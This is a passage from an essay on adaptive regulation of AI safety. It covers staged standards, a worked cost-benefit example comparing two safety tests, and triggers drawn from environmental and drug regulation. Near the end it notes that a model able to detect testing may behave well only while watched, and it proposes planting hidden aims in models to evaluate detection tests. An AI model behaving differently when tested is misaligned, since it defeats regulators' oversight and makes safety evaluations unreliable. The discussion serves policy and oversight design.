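| Moderate | Strong | Learn together, with incentives to cooperate | Voluntary convergence, with sanctions on defectors |
| Moderate | Weak | Learn together | Voluntary convergence |
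| Small | Either | No common action | No common action |

Where a country's policy has little effect on others, countries should set their own policies even if someone knows the best one, because a common policy would suppress variety for little benefit. Borrás and Radaelli put fisheries in this category, which is surprising because fish cross borders.

Where effects are moderate and nobody gains by defecting, governments can compare experiences until they find a solution and then move towards it at their own pace. In research policy, for example, no government is sure how to get universities and companies to work together, and none loses if another finds out. If governments are tempted to defect, the comparison needs some reward for cooperating, or it could become a race to the bottom. Once governments know the solution, they need sanctions for those that ignore it. Borrás and Radaelli's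 example is budget discipline, where the EU was considering cutting payments to governments that overspent.

Large effects strengthen the case for law. If governments know what to do but are tempted not to do it, only binding legislation is likely to hold them to it. If the temptation is weak, legislation can set the core rules and let governments converge voluntarily on the rest. Before anyone knows the solution, governments should learn together, and add sanctions if some would gain by cheating.

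The most capable AI models belong in this last group because their effects are large, the temptation to defect is strong and no solution is known. A regulator can apply "learning with sanctions" to them by punishing developers who refuse to run tests, hide the results or fail to report an incident. It can enforce these duties while leaving the choice of safeguard open, since it can't punish a developer for failing to adopt one that nobody has found.

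As evidence accumulates, a problem moves from the third column of the table to the fourth. Borrás and Radaelli argue that the use of reports and indicators should change at the same time. While governments are learning, they should avoid firm targets and ask why a result changed. An odd result may be the most interesting one at this stage. Once governments are converging, they need clear targets and reports that show who has met them, so a regulator that publishes a league table in the middle of a trial has switched too early.

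The table has only two levels of uncertainty, so a regulator can't use it to decide how much certainty is enough. That depends on how damaging a wrong choice would be and how long a comparison would take.

### A worked example with two tests

Suppose a regulator is choosing between safety tests A and B. One yields 10 units of benefit a year and the other yields 4, and the regulator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is the better test. If every developer uses the same test, the results are easier to compare, which adds 1 unit a year. The regulator expects the tests to stay useful for six years.

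If it makes A the standard now, the average benefit is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 1 = 8.6 units a year, or 51.6 over six years.

Alternatively, it could have half the developers use each test for two years. They would get (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7 units a year, or 14 in total. If the trial then reveals the better test, everyone uses it for the remaining four years and gets 11 units a year, or 44 in total, which brings the six-year total to 58. That is 1.6 units a year less than without the trial for the first two years, and 2.4 a year more for the last four.

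Fixing A now becomes the better choice if any one of these numbers changes enough:

- **Confidence in A.** If the chance that A is better is *p*, fixing it now yields 6 × (10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) + 1) = 36*p* + 30. This exceeds 58 when *p* is above about 0.78.
- **Reliability of the trial.** If the trial ends with the better test only a fraction *q* of the time, it yields 14 + 4 × (10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) + 1) = 34 + 24*q*. This falls below 51.6 when *q* is less than about 0.73.
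- **Time horizon.** Over *T* years, fixing A yields 8.6*T* and the trial yields 14 + 11(*T* − 2) = 11*T* − 8. Fixing A wins when *T* is less than about 3.3 years.

More generally, a trial lasting *L* years, including the time needed to adopt the winner, yields 11*T* − 4*L*. It beats fixing A only if *L* is less than 60 per cent of the tests' useful life. If the regulator ran a two-year trial and then took three years to write the standard while developers kept using both tests, it would get only 46 units, less than if it had fixed A at the start.

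The regulator can also update its confidence during the trial. Suppose the two tests sometimes disagree about a fault that researchers have planted in a model, and the better test is right in 70 per cent of those cases. One win for A raises the regulator's confidence that A is better from 60 to 78 per cent, and a second win raises it to 89 per cent. Halfway through the trial, the regulator would need about 87 per cent confidence to justify stopping, because it would get a definite answer after only one more year of comparison. It could therefore stop if A had two wins and no losses, but not if A had only one win.

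### If the worse test does all the damage

In the weakest-link case, the outcome depends on whether anyone relies on the worse test. If the regulator fixes A now, there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone relies on the worse test for six years, which gives an expected 2.4 years. If it runs the trial, somebody is certain to rely on the worse test for two years. The trial is still slightly better, but fixing A is better if the regulator is more than 67 per cent confident in it, or if the trial picks the wrong test more than 10 per cent of the time.

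The regulator could avoid much of this danger by requiring every developer to run both tests during the trial. Or it could make A the provisional standard while a government laboratory ran B on the same models, then switch after two years if B turned out to be better. Before the costs of running B and switching, this second plan yields 2 × 8.6 + 4 × 11 = 61.2 units, more than either of the other plans. Developers would rely on the worse test for an expected 0.8 years.

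A provisional standard does better than the side-by-side trial as long as switching reduces the payoff by less than 8 units, because the regulator has to switch only 40 per cent of the time. But if developers' investments in A make switching impossible, the provisional standard becomes permanent and yields 51.6. Laboratory tests of B would also reveal less than a full trial, since no developer would yet have a reason to game B.

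The model assumes that even the worse test is of some use, that neither test loses value as AI models change, and that a bad year can be made up later, which isn't true of an irreversible disaster. It also leaves out who bears the burden, and measures benefits in units that people with different goals would not agree on. The 60 per cent figure is a judgement that an advocate of B would dispute. The example is therefore more useful for showing which facts matter than for producing an answer.

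### Planned adaptive regulation

A provisional standard needs someone to collect evidence and someone with a duty to act on it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for both in American regulation. They counted a programme as planned adaptation only if the government had committed to re-examining the rule from scratch and had made a systematic effort to produce new facts for the review.

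They started with 32 initiatives and ended with five. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative or had dealt with anything substantial. Those dropped included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, had published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

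The most developed of the five programmes concerns air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for major pollutants every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the science and outside specialists check the summary. Policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit.

Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. The agency had first regulated all suspended particles, mainly out of concern about visible black smoke. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The reviews changed what the agency measured as well as how much it allowed, but they often ran late, and several began only after lawsuits.

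In air safety, reviews follow accidents instead of fixed dates. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to change its rules. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight in 1974. By the time of the survey, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out over 80 per cent of them.

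Drug regulation offers a precedent for a provisional stage. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and for a limited group of patients. The regulator then follows those patients through registries and health records and adjusts the licence. An AI regulator could do something similar with a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not with one whose weights anybody can download.

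McCray and colleagues found that agencies had legitimate reasons to avoid planned adaptation. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a rule can make an agency look weak, and reviewing existing rules takes money away from writing new ones. Regulated companies may also prefer a poor rule to a changing one. But people have little reason to fund research into whether a rule works if they all treat it as permanent.

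In each of the five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. That seems sensible for AI too, since officials who wrote a safety test may be slow to notice that it has failed. The survey shows that planned adaptation is possible in dangerous industries, but it was informal and didn't compare the results with those of ordinary rules.

### Adaptive policy pathways

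Dutch water planners have a similar problem with longer lead times. They can't know how far the sea will rise by 2100, but a dyke or a pumping station may take decades to plan and build. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose a method with ten steps, which come down to these:

1. The planners define success in terms they can measure, such as a water shortage no more than once in ten years.
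2. They list possible actions and estimate each one's "sell-by date", when it would stop meeting the objective. The date is earlier if the climate changes quickly and later if it changes slowly.
3. They draw a map of the possible sequences of actions, showing where they could switch from one to another.
4. They choose a first action, along with anything needed to keep later options open.
5. They choose signposts, which are the facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values that set off the next action.

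Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the freshwater supply from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years. Using water more efficiently would help for longer and suited people with quite different political views, so it made a good first step. Raising the lake by more than a metre could wait until after 2080, but only if the government restricted building on the land the higher water would cover.

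A policy's sell-by date depends on its goal as well as on the climate. Newer model results suggested that the existing policy could last about 50 years if the Dutch accepted a shortage once in ten years. Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has failed. A trigger for AI would have the same problem if nobody had decided how much risk was acceptable.

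*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) sets out criteria for a good signpost. Planners must be able to measure it, and it must give few false alarms and leave enough time to act. Decision-makers must also find it convincing, and it must fit the way they work.

These qualities can conflict. Flood damage convinces people but comes late, and it depends on how much people have built near the water. The global sea level gives an earlier signal than measurements on the Dutch coast, but it feels more remote. For AI, the equivalent choice is between counting incidents and measuring what models can do in tests, and a regulator would want both.

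A group of ten experts watches for such signals for the Dutch government. One of its first warnings was that the sea might rise faster than the official scenarios assumed. The government responded with more research but did not yet change the plan. This was a reasonable response to a weak signal, though it also shows how easily a warning can lead to another study.

### From shared vocabulary to a binding standard

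These methods could fit together in a sequence of three stages for AI safety.

| Stage | What everyone shares | Move up when | Reopen when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions, report forms and a way to record predictions | Separate teams classify the same cases alike, and at least one test reliably finds planted faults | Many reports fit no category, or an inquiry finds a warning sign that the form had no place for |
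| Provisional test | One required test, with rivals run alongside it and an expiry date | The test has predicted behaviour after release better than its rivals for at least two generations of models, and elected officials have set the acceptable risk | A rival finds more planted faults, nearly every model passes, or the expiry date arrives |
| Binding standard | The test, a pass mark and penalties | There is no higher stage | A model that passed causes harm that the test should have predicted, scores improve while incidents don't fall, or the review date arrives |

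Moving up a stage requires evidence about the test, and moving to the last stage also requires a decision about the goal. A technical committee can recommend a test, but it shouldn't make the decision about the goal.

The regulator also has to decide what happens if a provisional test expires before anyone has agreed on its replacement. If the duty to test ends, developers who dislike the test will try to delay the review. If everything continues as before, developers who have invested in the test will try to delay the review. Parliament could instead keep the test as a minimum but end any legal protection that comes from passing it. Both groups would then have a reason to finish the review.

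Institutions sometimes have to reopen more than the choice of test. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, distinguish learning about a system from learning about how people make decisions about it. Their main example is duck hunting in the United States. Officials use four models that differ on how hunting and crowding affect the ducks. Each year they compare the models' predictions with the latest counts, give more weight to the more accurate models, and choose from a few sets of hunting rules.

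The managers also reconsider the goals, the available rules and the monitoring from time to time. The official aim has been the largest possible long-term harvest, but managers now pay more attention to whether hunters are satisfied and keep taking part. People's priorities had changed, and the managers needed a way to take that into account because they could not have learned which aim was right by counting ducks.

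Williams and Brown suggest signs that the set of options needs another look. An option that nobody ever picks may be useless, and two models that always make the same prediction can be reduced to one. If every model keeps predicting badly, the right one is probably missing. Likewise, a regulator whose tests all fail to predict what AI models do after release should stop ranking those tests and look for another kind, which may mean going back a stage.

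### Applying the sequence to three problems

**Incident report formats** are ready or nearly ready for a binding standard. Most sensible forms would include similar questions, so choosing the second-best one would do little harm, and having a common format would be worth more than searching for the best one. If the two options in the worked example yielded 10 and 9 units instead of 10 and 4, making A the standard now would yield 63.6 units and a two-year trial only 63.

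The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents is a precedent for a standard AI incident form. Mengesha credits it with letting different organisations interpret an incident quickly, without arguing about definitions during a crisis. AI incidents have less clear boundaries than nuclear ones, so the form should include space for free text. Filing should be mandatory because a company that reports its failures may look worse than one that stays silent. Governments could adopt the same form while keeping different reporting deadlines.

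**Tests for dangerous capabilities** belong at the provisional stage. For at least some dangers, researchers can already check what a model can do, so they can compare tests quickly. But the best test for today's models may be too easy for next year's. If a test stays useful for one year, the 60 per cent rule leaves about seven months to run a trial and adopt the winner.

A regulator could require one common test for each main danger and let developers add their own tests. It could replace each common test every year unless that test still performed better than the alternatives. Mengesha points out that developers' capability thresholds remain internal to each company. A common test would show whether two companies mean the same thing when they claim to have reached the same level.

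**Proof that a model's goals are safe** should stay at the first stage for now. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well for that reason, and nobody can check its true goals afterwards to see which test was right. A trial wastes time if the regulator can't use it to distinguish good tests from bad ones. In the worked example, a two-year trial from which the regulator learned nothing would yield 48.4 units, less than fixing A at the start.

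That result doesn't justify choosing a goal test now, because it depends on the worse test still doing some good. A worthless test of a model's goals could do harm by leading a government to allow something it would otherwise have forbidden.

To make the trials more informative, researchers could train several models to pursue a hidden aim, mix them with ordinary models and ask separate teams to find them. A test could move to the provisional stage if most teams using it found the hidden aims, rarely flagged ordinary models, and still succeeded when the models had learned how the test worked. Even then, a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

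In the meantime, governments can make binding rules that don't depend on such a test. They can require developers to give outside researchers access, publish failed tests and limit what their models may do without supervision. A certificate that a model has good goals shouldn't exempt its developer from those limits.

### Are triggers just standards set in ignorance?

A sceptic could object that this sequence only moves the guesswork, since people who know too little to choose a safety standard also know too little to choose the score that should trigger one. Nie and Schultz (2011) provide some support for this objection in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*. They studied American land and wildlife agencies that had promised to act if monitoring showed a particular result, and found that people who liked the idea of triggers still disagreed about where to set them.

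In Alaska's Tongass National Forest, the Forest Service planned to open less valuable roadless areas to logging first, and to open more valuable ones only if the timber harvest reached certain levels. This trigger turned one argument about values into several, because conservationists objected to the harvest levels, the ranking of the areas, and a total limit on logging that the plan left unchanged.

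Triggers do require judgement, as the objection says, but a mistaken trigger need not do as much damage as a mistaken standard. If a trigger only starts a review, setting it too low wastes some of the reviewers' time, whereas a mistaken standard makes every developer do the wrong thing until somebody changes it. Nie and Schultz compare triggers to traffic lights. A yellow light calls for caution or extra safeguards, and a red light marks a limit that nobody may cross. When people know little, they can use yellow lights freely and reserve red ones for irreversible harms.

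Some triggers need hardly any knowledge. A review every two years or an investigation after every serious accident requires no forecast, and both can catch some of the cases in which a numerical trigger measures the wrong thing.

Numerical triggers have to allow for the time needed to respond. Haasnoot and colleagues find the latest date for starting a new policy by working backwards from the point where the current one would fail. Suppose a measured ability doubles every 3.6 months and a government needs nine months to prepare its response. The ability will double two and a half times before the government is ready, so the trigger has to be set at about 18 per cent of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every seven months, a trigger at 41 per cent would be early enough.

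An early trigger will sometimes be a false alarm. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) found in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* that planners could set triggers that would almost certainly come before the harm, but could not easily avoid acting too soon. A regulator could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second reading. If each quarterly measurement has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the chance to 0.25 per cent. But the second reading takes another three months, in which AI abilities might nearly double. The wait is probably worth it for a local harm, but probably not for a possible pandemic.

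The regulator should be able to revise its triggers as it learns, but this power exposes it to pressure from companies. A company about to reach a threshold has a strong incentive to argue that the threshold is too low. Parliament could require the regulator to publish any change, with its reasons, before the next measurements begin. The body that takes the measurements should be independent of both the companies and the officials who would have to act on the results.

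Weak enforcement may be a bigger problem than lack of knowledge. In a grazing case in Colorado, environmentalists complained that the Forest Service had kept the same number of cattle on damaged land while promising to monitor it for at least three years. The court upheld the plan and declined to assume that the agency would break its promises. Nie and Schultz conclude that agencies can make such commitments binding if they choose to. They recommend enforceable actions with deadlines and a plan that specifies who will do the monitoring and who will pay for it.

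The Colorado case also shows that the rule in force before the trigger matters as much as the trigger. If developers may release anything until the evidence reaches a certain level, they gain from every delay in collecting it. But if they may release only to a limited number of users until the evidence is good enough, they have a reason to help produce it. Parliament has to choose between these rules before the evidence arrives, and the choice depends on how much risk people will accept in the meantime.
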